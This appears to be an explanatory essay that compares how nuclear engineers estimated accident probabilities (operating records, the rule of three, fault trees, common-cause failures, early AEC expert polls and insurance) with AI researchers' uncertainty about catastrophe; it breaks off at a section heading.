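# Operating experience and expert confidence about catastrophe: nuclear and chemical engineering compared with AI

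## What is an operating record, and why might its absence leave AI experts unsure?

An operating record is a tally of how long a technology has run in real use, what failed and how badly. Commercial nuclear power has a long one. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that developers build on them, so far has nothing comparable. A reactor engineer who is asked about meltdowns can give a calculated frequency. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report from the research office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, gives a range for American plants of about four in a million to one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The engineer can also cite over 20,000 years of reactor operation in 36 countries, a figure from the World Nuclear Association's *Safety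 of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The association represents the industry, so it has an interest in how the figures look. An AI researcher who is asked about catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse, can cite neither kind of number.

Many AI researchers give a probability of catastrophe, and their answers differ widely. One proposed explanation is that the engineers who built reactors and chemical plants were confident because they had failure data, analyses of specified accidents and years of operating experience, while AI researchers are unsure because they have none of these. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some of its terms need defining first.

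### What engineers count

The 20,000 figure is a sum of reactor-years. One reactor operating for a year adds one reactor-year, and so do four reactors that each run for three months. A taxi firm can pool mileage in the same way. If its cars have driven ten million miles between them, the owner can calculate how many crashes they had per million miles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that the world's power reactors had accumulated over 18,329 reactor-years by the end of 2019.

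Pooling operating records works only if the reactors are sufficiently alike. Dividing the world's reactor accidents by its reactor-years assumes that all plants are identical, run under the same conditions, and have not changed over the decades. Siu and colleagues reject that assumption for whole plants, because designs and sites differ and because owners have improved their plants after real accidents and after studies of hypothetical ones. They find it approximately valid for single components, so a record can be good evidence about a type of pump but much weaker evidence about a whole power station.

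The result also depends on which events are counted. The World Nuclear Association lists three significant accidents at nuclear power plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, an article on the energy-data website Visualizing Energy, counts every event that damaged a reactor core. Its total is ten by the end of 2021, with the three meltdowns at Fukushima counted as one event.

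Core damage is overheating that severely damages or melts a reactor's fuel, whether or not any radioactivity gets out. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but by the World Nuclear Association's account the plant contained the effects as its designers intended, and the radiation harmed no one. Engineers cite the core damage frequency, which is the estimated or observed number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. This differs from the probability of catastrophe that people ask about with AI, because a steel vessel with walls up to 30 centimetres thick and a containment building with at least a metre of reinforced concrete normally separate a melting core from the public. An engineer who is confident that no catastrophe will happen relies on those barriers as well as on a low core damage frequency.

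A failure mode is a specific way in which a component or system can go wrong. A smoke alarm, for example, can stay silent during a fire because its battery is flat, or go off when someone makes toast because its sensor is too sensitive. A householder who knows about both failure modes can test the battery and move the alarm away from the kitchen, but these precautions don't help with a failure mode the householder has never heard of.

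Engineers and regulators use the failure modes they know to select accidents that a plant must survive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines such an accident as a postulated one that a facility must withstand without losing the equipment that protects public health and safety. Similarly, a town might build its river wall for a four-metre flood, although a five-metre flood remains possible. The Commission's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes the reactor equivalent of the larger flood, which is an accident sequence that can happen but that designers did not fully consider because they judged it too unlikely.

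It helps a great deal if a machine's behaviour is bounded, meaning that physics or design demonstrably keeps it within known limits. An open pan of water on a stove stays at about 100°C however high the flame, until the pan boils dry. Most reactors have a comparable limit in the core. Past a certain temperature the chain reaction becomes less efficient, and when steam forms in the cooling water fewer neutrons go on to split atoms, so the reaction slows down without anyone touching a control. In the 1950s and 1960s engineers in Idaho deliberately tested experimental reactors to destruction to check this, and the World Nuclear Association reports that even large surges stopped on their own. Other limits come from design. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* defines the term partly through the values that engineers set for controlling parameters as "reference bounds of design", some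 of which come from calculations or experiments on a postulated accident.

The set of frontier AI models changes by definition as newer models replace older ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was a frontier model when it was released but no longer is. Nuclear reactors stay in use much longer. According to the IAEA, more than 65% of the world's nuclear capacity had been in operation for over 30 years at the end of 2019. The turnover in AI models raises the question of how far experience with one model applies to its successor, as with a taxi fleet whose owner keeps replacing the cars.

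### The argument and its parts

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made an early comparison of nuclear engineering with AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They write that nuclear reactors rest on "solid, well-established and well-understood theoretical principles", which inform the engineering, and that engineers stress-test the components to the extreme. AI, they say, has no comprehensive theory, and its inner workings remain a mystery even to the people who create it. Since nuclear accidents happen despite this understanding, they argue that we should expect more trouble with AI.

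Hendrycks and colleagues also argue from experience. They list substances that people thought were safe for years before the harm came to light, including asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide, and they recommend releasing new technologies slowly so that flaws have time to surface. Their AI example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers who set out to attack it found a previously unknown flaw, and human amateurs who knew about the flaw could beat the program consistently. The example supports their view that AI systems have unexpected failure modes. It is also a reason not to put too much faith in an operating record, since KataGo's victories over people who did not know about the flaw did not reveal it.

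They conclude that AI will be hard to control and to make safe. They do not use the contrast to explain why experts' probabilities vary, so that explanation needs its own argument. The full explanation consists of three claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

One historical claim is that engineers' confidence rested on evidence. Nuclear specialists have historically rated the risk of their technology lower than the public has, and today they can cite an operating record in support. *Safety of Nuclear Power*, a position statement from the American Nuclear Society, their professional body, cites this record, tracing the field's approach to safety back to nearly 75 years and 19,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. But today's record cannot explain anyone's confidence in 1960. Testing the claim requires looking at what engineers believed when they had few reactor-years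 to count, and at how accurate their figures later proved. If they were just as confident before the evidence came in, their confidence must have had another source.

Another claim is that frontier AI lacks this evidence. Checking this means listing the failure rates, specified accidents, demonstrated limits and recorded amount of use that AI does have. The list need not be empty, because people already use AI systems on a large scale, and that use produces some kind of experience, whether or not it bears on catastrophe.

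The remaining claim is that AI researchers are unsure because they lack an operating record. Even if engineers had this evidence and AI researchers lack it, the researchers might be unsure for another reason, such as disagreement about what future systems will be able to do, which no record of present systems would settle. A test of the claim would look for signs that the missing evidence affects their estimates. Even if it does, those estimates might not be reasonable, because a person can have an understandable reason for a belief and still hold it with the wrong degree of confidence.

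*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI development, comes closer to the causal claim. It treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says that, relative to nuclear energy, the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks "can seem unclear". Not knowing the sources is a separate problem from not knowing the likelihood. A reactor engineer who is unsure how often cores melt still knows that in a meltdown the fuel overheats and radioactive material may escape. AI researchers have no agreed description of the event whose probability they are estimating.

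### High, uncertain and disputed probabilities

People who call AI experts "unsure about catastrophe" may mean that the experts think the probability is high, that each expert would give a wide range for it, or that the experts disagree with one another. The lack of an operating record does not affect all three equally.

Risk analysts distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance in a process from uncertainty that comes from the limits of their own knowledge. Rolling a fair die involves only the first kind, because the probability of a six is known to be one in six. If a six meant disaster, that probability would be alarming, but nobody would dispute it or put a range around it. Siu and colleagues use a pump to illustrate both kinds. The number of times it fails in a series of trials is a matter of chance, but analysts do not know its underlying failure rate exactly, and more trials would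 tell them more about it.

In their example of a wide range, an analyst estimates a plant's core damage frequency with a 5th percentile of one accident in a million reactor-years and a 95th percentile of one in 10,000. The analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of 100. Every value in the range is small, so a wide range is compatible with a low probability.

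The two are not fully independent, though, because with a lognormal distribution, greater uncertainty alone raises the mean. On the lognormal distribution that Siu and colleagues assume for this plant, the median (the value that the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below) is one in 100,000, while the mean is 2.7 in 100,000 because the distribution has a long upper tail. If the analyst knew less and widened the range tenfold at each end, so that it ran from one in ten million to one in a thousand, the median would stay the same but the mean would rise to about one in 2,000, some fifty times the median.

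Experts can also disagree when they share the same record. After Fukushima, several authors divided the world's reactor accidents by its reactor-years, and Siu and colleagues list results from about 1 to 20 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Some of the gap arises because the highest figure covers only one family of reactors. Much of the rest comes from what each author chose to count. In 2011 Cochran counted eleven accidents and obtained a rate of 8 per 10,000 for the world's power reactors. In 2012 Kaiser counted three, treating Fukushima as a single accident, and obtained 2 per 10,000. Nobody in this dispute had secret information, and a reader can see where the counts differ and decide which choice was better.

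Two further calculations from the same report show how a longer record narrows a range. American light-water reactors, the country's standard type, had had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. That record alone gives 5th and 95th percentiles of about one in 100,000 and eight in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 80 apart. Six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years worldwide give two and seven in 10,000, a factor of three and a half, if all the plants are assumed to be alike. A growing record also brings people who started with different opinions closer to agreement, provided that they agree on what to count. AI researchers have no agreed unit of exposure and no agreed event, so each of them can keep the opinion they started with. The lack of a record therefore most directly affects how wide the ranges are and how much the experts disagree.

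An operating record lets experts put an upper limit on the probability of an accident. If a thousand similar machines each run for three years without a serious accident, a rate above one accident per 1,000 machine-years becomes hard to believe, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 machine-years without one is only about 5%. Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI catastrophe, so counting accidents cannot settle a disagreement between an expert who says the probability is 1% and one who says 50%. The lack of a record is not evidence that catastrophe is likely. A single percentage also hides which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. An expert who answers "10%" may have specific reasons to expect disaster, or may be averaging over a range so wide that its upper end dominates the result.

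## How do engineers put a figure on an accident that has not happened?

An accident-free record puts an upper limit on the accident rate, and that limit falls slowly as the record grows. Suppose that accidents at a type of plant happen randomly and independently, at an average rate of r per year. The number of accidents in T years then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rT). If the rate is one accident per 100 years, the chance of a century without one is 37%, so a clean century would not be very surprising.

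Statisticians set an upper limit on the accident rate by finding the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. At a constant rate r, the chance of no accidents in time T is e^(−rT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, so r is about 3/T, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate may be higher, but in that case the clean record had less than a 5% chance of occurring. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can say that its risk is probably below 1 in 100, but the record alone does not support a lower limit.

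The world has a little over 400 power reactors, so they accumulate roughly 400 reactor-years every year. After one year without core damage, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the core damage rate of 0.0075 per reactor-year. That is 75 times the top of the range that Siu and colleagues give for American plants. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would take 60,000 reactor-years without core damage. The industry has so far accumulated about a third of that number, and there were accidents during that time.

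| Clean reactor-years | 95% upper limit per reactor-year | Time 400 reactors would need |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 133 | 1 year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 years |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 150 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 750 years |

A single accident raises the limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the fleet would need about 95,000 reactor-years instead of 60,000 to support the same claim. The same arithmetic restricts what anyone can prove about driverless cars from test mileage.

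The upper limit given by the rule of three is not an estimate of the rate, and using it as one can cause serious errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening test for rare metabolic disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive. To work out the chance that she was ill, the researchers needed the test's false alarm rate, but it had not yet given a false alarm. The rate that best fits that record is zero, which would make the illness certain. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 13,000, which puts the chance of illness under 2% because the disorder affects only one baby in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with what medical experts knew about the test and arrived at about 5%, so the supposedly cautious limit on false alarms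 had understated the chance that she was ill.

### What the analyst believed beforehand

Their method was Bayesian. A Bayesian analyst states a belief about the accident rate, called the prior, before seeing the record, then uses the record to revise it. A common prior for accident rates is the gamma distribution, whose two parameters work like an imaginary earlier record of *a* accidents in *b* years. After *T* more years with no accident, the analyst's average estimate is *a*/(*b* + *T*). If *b* is 100 years, 400 accident-free years cut the estimate by 80%, but if *b* is 10,000 years, they cut it by only 4%.

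An analyst who claims to know nothing in advance can treat every rate as equally plausible. The 95% limit is then 3/T again, but it now means that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/T. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this prior to show that after T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). The chance of a second failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. An engineer with no other knowledge of a system would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion.

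Engineers usually do have other knowledge, so Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much of it they would need. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the engineer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting another million. One prior that leads to this conclusion gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised the figure by only four percentage points. Another prior they tried started at 49.9%. In both cases, nearly all of the engineer's final confidence came from the prior.

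With so little data, even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different answers. Winkler and colleagues discuss 167 patients who received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of such a reaction at 1.8%. Treating all risks as equally plausible gives almost exactly the same limit, but other commonly used priors give a far lower one. Winkler and colleagues preferred to start from the known risk of the old agent, about 15 reactions per 10,000 patients, and got a limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

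Semkow (2023), of the New York State Department of Health, compared several priors for counts of zero. He too found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, but the prior he recommended came from a general mathematical principle, maximum entropy. Specialists in this problem therefore agree that an estimate needs something besides the record, but they disagree about what that should be.

### Testing a system that should almost never fail

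Direct testing is impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The requirement is this strict because fleets are large. If a critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft just meets it for 30 years, the chance that at least one of those systems fails catastrophically is still about 10%, and each aircraft has many such systems.

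In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing a similar figure would require. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten. A test with no failures would have to last about three times as long to support the figure with 95% confidence.

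Testers repair the faults they find, so the program improves. Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly this works with data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the program was more than three times as reliable, but they had run it for 70 times the new average. Testers find the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can gain confidence that it has not only by running the program for a long time again.

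Programs that rarely receive inputs can be exceptions, because testers can run the inputs much faster than they arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day, and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could test it to the aviation standard in 1.3 years. A flight control system takes in at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate would be no faster than normal operation. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

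Cheaper computing has since made long simulated tests practical. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this, but they point out that engineers must then question the simulation and the program that marks the answers right or wrong. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can claim, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect. They maintain their main conclusion that some requirements are too strict for engineers to demonstrate before a system goes into use. The protection system for a reactor then proposed in Britain was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

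### Breaking the accident into parts

Atwood (2014) lists three ways to deal with equipment that has never failed. An analyst can accept a pessimistic upper limit, borrow data from similar equipment, or break the system into parts that have failed often enough to provide data. Reactor engineers rely heavily on the third. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that severe accidents are too rare for statistics on whole plants to be very informative, but pumps, valves and relays fail often.

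For the first decades, though, engineers judged reactor safety without relying on a calculated accident frequency. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) sums up the early approach as "the three D's": design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. In a design-basis analysis, engineers choose an accident, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. They make pessimistic assumptions, including the failure of one of the safety components meant to respond, and calculate whether the fuel and the building stay within their limits. If they do, a regulator learns that the plant should survive this pipe break, but not how often pipes break or how likely two safety components are to fail together.

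Defence in depth protects against errors in that analysis by providing several layers of safety, each in case the earlier ones fail. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger list the layers for a nuclear plant in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. Operators try to keep the plant in normal operation, correct any deviations, and control the accidents that engineers designed it to handle. If that fails, they try to manage the accident inside the plant and protect the building that confines the radioactivity. The last layer is the emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation.

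Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first such assessment for nuclear power. The method relies on two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. For example, a plant might lose its normal cooling once in ten years. The tree then branches at each safeguard, first on whether the reactor shuts down and then on whether the emergency pumps deliver water. Each path ends with either a safe plant or a damaged core. The analyst calculates a path's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initial event by the probability of each branch along the way. Chemical engineers use a simplified form of this calculation called layer-of-protection analysis.

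A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and supplies the probabilities for the branches. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps and either one can cool the core alone. A pump does not deliver water if its motor fails to start (say, once in 200 demands), if a valve sticks (once in 250), or if the start signal does not arrive (once in 1,000). Any one of these faults is enough to stop the pump, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets one failure in 100 demands. The plant loses emergency cooling only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies one in 100 by one in 100 and gets one in 10,000. If the plant needs the pumps once in ten years, this path leads to core damage once in 100,000 years.

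Testing one type of pump takes far less evidence than testing a pair of pumps together. To show by direct testing that both pumps in the pair fail together less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers would need 30,000 joint tests without a double failure. To show that this type of pump fails less than once in 100 demands, they need 300 tests without a failure. They usually have more evidence than that, because pumps of the same type run in many plants and the maintenance logs record real failures. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2003), written for American nuclear plants, uses the term "basic event" for each such component failure, which the fault tree does not break down further and whose probability engineers estimate from data.

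Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that NASA stopped using numerical risk estimates and relied on qualitative methods until it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

A real assessment covers far more than two pumps. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, describe that plant's model, which has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and 21,730 basic events, including human errors and equipment out for maintenance. It starts from more than 200 initiating events, among them 66 internal fires, 26 earthquakes, three kinds of aircraft crash and a solar storm. The documentation runs to more than 10,000 pages, and only highly specialised experts can try to understand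 all of it.

A model like this first produces a core damage frequency. Analysts can then extend it to estimate the chance that the containment fails and radioactivity escapes, and then the resulting deaths and illness. Sornette and colleagues estimate that large early releases are about a tenth as frequent as core damage. Few assessments estimate the effects on the public, the part most directly relevant to catastrophe. Wheatley and colleagues consider the method better for comparing designs than for estimating the absolute level of risk.

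### When safeguards fail together

The figure of one in 10,000 for the two pumps is correct only if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. But pumps of the same make share a designer, a maintenance crew, a power supply and perhaps a room that can flood. They can therefore suffer a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

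If each pump still fails once in 100 demands, but 10% of its failures have a cause that also stops the other pump, then a shared cause stops both pumps once in 1,000 demands. Each pump's remaining failures, nine in 1,000 demands, are independent and coincide about eight times in 100,000 demands. The total probability that both pumps fail on a given demand is therefore 0.00108, or about one in 900. This raises the frequency of core damage in the example from once in 100,000 years to about once in 9,000.

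Adding a third identical pump barely helps. All three still fail together about once in 1,000 demands, because the shared cause stops them all. If the failures were independent, that would happen once in a million demands. A pump of a different design with its own power source would help far more. The answer also depends heavily on the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause, and there are few data on this because joint failures are rare. At 2% the pair fails about once in 3,400 demands, and at 20% about once in 480.

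Around 1970, American reactor experts disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when the plant needed it. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety advisers, estimated about one failure in 1,000 demands. Wellock reports that Epler allowed for a single cause disabling several parts at once, such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect, and that such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. No operating record could have supported General Electric's figure, which was lower than the lowest of these by a factor of about 40 billion, and one defective batch of relays was enough to make it irrelevant.

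Software engineers hoped to gain reliability in the same way, by having separate teams write versions of a program and using the majority's output. Butler and Finelli calculate the result for three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

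In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every team. The programs failed on average seven times in 10,000 runs, so the result doesn't show how very reliable programs behave, but no feasible experiment would show that either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together once in ten million hours, while the assumption of independence gives a rate more than 300 times lower. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the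 testers could easily take this as proof that the versions were independent.

### What the method needs in order to work

Breaking an accident into parts lets engineers estimate its probability without very long experience, but they have to make assumptions about the plant. The most obvious is that they have listed all the ways it can fail. Leaving out a path to an accident always makes the total too low. Wheatley and colleagues write that nobody can prove such a list complete. They cite a check of significant precursors, which are events that completed part of the path to a severe accident without reaching it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models had not captured 30% of those that occurred at US plants between 2000 and 2010.

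Analysts can allow for the possibility that a model is wrong by estimating its probability. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the chance that an assumption holds and, as a pessimistic limit, supposing that the system fails whenever it does not. For a milder case, suppose that a model gives one accident in 100,000 years, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true rate is one in 1,000 years. That 1% chance doubles the overall estimate to about two accidents in 100,000 years. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s took a blunter approach, barring analysts from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever their calculations gave.

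Analysts must also know how failures depend on one another, including whether disturbances are more or less likely when a safeguard is out of service. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, criticise the usual practice of multiplying the frequency of initiating events by the average fraction of time that protection is unavailable. If a safeguard is out of service 1% of the time and the plant has one serious disturbance a year, this method gives an unprotected disturbance once in 100 years. But if the maintenance that takes the safeguard out of service also makes a disturbance five times as likely, the true figure is about one in 21 years. Wortman and colleagues conclude that published core damage frequencies are too low, but their mathematics shows only that the usual calculation is wrong when disturbances and safeguard outages are linked.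 The direction of the error depends on the link. If operators postpone maintenance during the storm season, for example, the calculated frequency can be too high.

Engineers can pool records from different components, as from different plants, only if the conditions were similar. A valve's record in clean water is a poor guide to how it will behave in seawater. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how far success with earlier products carries over to a new one. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, and the engineer knows nothing else, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes there is still a one-in-12 chance of failure, assuming the new product is like the old ones. Mechanical engineers can often strengthen the case for a new product by changing a design a little at a time, or by testing a part under more stress than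 it will ever meet in service. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Engineers have no such assurance with software, because a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next one, even if that input is not extreme.

The estimate is also valid only while conditions outside the plant stay within those the model covers. Sornette and colleagues criticise assessments for treating a plant as an essentially closed system, considering one reactor at a time, and assuming a good safety culture. An earthquake or flood can hit several reactors and the roads to them at once, and then the failure rates engineers collected under normal conditions no longer apply.

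Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. A seized standby pump looks like a working one until someone tries to start it. If such a pump breaks down once in ten years on average, it will be out of order about one time in 240 when the plant needs it if the crew tests it monthly, and about one time in 20 if they test it yearly. If the test starts the motor without opening the valve, the log will record no failures for a valve that may have been stuck for years. Butler and Finelli point out that a software tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

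When the conditions hold, the method can support a figure far lower than an accident-free record could establish, but that figure is still an inference. During the argument over emergency shutdown, the regulator's staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years, and one in ten million for any single type of accident. Wellock remarks that it would take generations of operation to verify such a number. By the rule of three, verifying the one-in-ten-million figure would take 30 million accident-free reactor-years, or 30,000 years with 1,000 reactors. Engineers who were confident at the time that a reactor would not cause a catastrophe had seen thousands of pumps start and valves close, but they had never observed the frequency of a catastrophe and had to work it out from the parts.

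## How sure were nuclear experts before reactors had a record?

Between 1950 and 1971, American nuclear experts had to judge the chance of a catastrophe with very little operating experience, much as AI researchers do now. The government's reactors had run since the war without a serious accident, but there were few of them, and in 1956 utilities were still planning or building the first large power plants. Some experts were unsure, as would be expected if a lack of experience causes uncertainty, but others gave probabilities far lower than those that engineers now give for American plants.

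### A one-in-a-million wish

The early worries concerned the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of independent experts, led by the physicist Edward Teller. The committee had no accident data, so it relied on distance. It called for an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to one-hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). For a Hanford reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, the radius was five miles. The committee said that, given what was known at the time, it could not recommend letting people live any closer. Some of the zones extended beyond the Hanford site, but the government needed the plutonium. The committee asked General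 Electric, which ran Hanford, for foolproof safety devices, but the company never found any.

By 1950 the committee had come to fear that a reactor could run out of control and explode with more force than anyone had imagined. Wellock reports that the committee suggested that year that proof of a one-in-a-million probability of disaster would dispel its concerns, and that it knew risk was already assessed this way for other technologies. General Electric was confident that it had not underestimated the damage from an accident, but it had too little operating experience and computing power to calculate how likely one was.

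In 1953, General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so that analysts could examine each link separately and then combine the results. Probabilistic risk assessment later used the same principle. After eight months, however, General Electric realised that it could not get realistic figures. It lacked data, and its staff could not think of all the ways a reactor might fail. Bartel adds that the statisticians did not know reactors and the engineers did not know statistics.

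By 1955 the committee had a new name and a new chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, but it was no more confident. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, but they took little comfort from this. Without accidents there were no statistics of the kind that insurers use, so deciding which risks to accept required judgement. They called reactors "deceptively safe", warned that nobody could count on the good luck continuing, and said that operators should be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day. The rule of three supports this advice, since ten accident-free years at one reactor rule out only rates above about one accident every three years.

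They could say much more about the possible damage. They calculated that a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts produces about 100 kilograms of radioactive fission products in a year, enough to contaminate a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres square to the highest level they considered tolerable for daily exposure.

### What the insurers would cover

In 1954 a new law opened nuclear power to private companies, which would be liable for any accident. Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, but reactors had none. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan's official history of early nuclear regulation, recounts that Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, warned Congress that the damage from one accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. The Atomic Energy Commission then gave ten insurance executives access to its records and facilities. They reported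 in June 1955 that the potential for catastrophe was remote but more serious than anything then known in industry.

By May 1956 the insurers had formed three pools, which together offered about $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. The limit on reactor cover is weak evidence that insurers expected accidents, because it was four times the previous maximum and because an insurer may refuse a risk that could bankrupt it even if it thinks the loss very unlikely.

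The utilities wanted more. In 1955, Consolidated Edison of New York told Congress that the insurance problem would not delay its reactor. A year later, its president said the company would build the reactor but would not fuel it until someone solved the problem. Philip Sporn, president of another utility, American Gas and Electric, pointed out that only running reactors could supply the missing data on accidents, but companies would not run them without protection against the largest claims.

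Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy proposed that the government pay for damage above what private insurance covered, up to $500 million. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, had no hard evidence for this figure and picked it because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC's staff preferred no limit, since nobody could estimate the size of the risk. For the same reason, they saw no sound way to set a fee for the government's cover, though the government's budget office insisted on charging a fee.

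At the hearings in May 1956, AEC officials said they did not expect a catastrophic accident but could not guarantee against one. McCullough told the committee that reactors could keep their excellent safety record through careful design, skilled operation, adequate maintenance and "a good deal of luck". After hearing about the precautions, Senator Clinton Anderson wondered why the programme was necessary. Senator Henry Jackson answered that a small chance of an accident did not mean the damage would be small.

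In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required plant builders to carry a limited amount of private insurance, made the government responsible for further damage, and capped the total at $560 million, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. Companies could then build reactors even though no one had worked out how likely an accident was. Insurers similarly lack loss experience with AI.

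### A poll of experts

While the bill was pending, the Joint Committee asked for a study of what a severe accident would do. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the work, and the AEC published it in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. In its worst case, a reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The study estimated that such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, about twelve times the total the Price-Anderson Act would cover. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear publication, notes that the study placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city.

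The AEC's summary describes a catastrophic accident as "extremely unlikely". This judgement came from a poll of experts. Wellock puts the result at around one in a million per reactor-year, while other accounts give a range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The AEC admitted that nobody knew, or would ever know, the exact probability.

Some of the experts refused to give any number because, according to Bartel, they considered the probability unknowable and did not want to support the idea that anyone could calculate it. The poll's range therefore leaves out the most unsure experts. If they had answered with the widest range they thought possible, the poll would have looked much less reassuring.

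Even without them, the range was too wide to be of much use to an insurer. To cover a $7 billion loss, an insurer would need to collect $70,000 a year from each reactor, before expenses, if the probability was one in 100,000 a year, but only $7 if it was one in a billion.

### Two answers to one question

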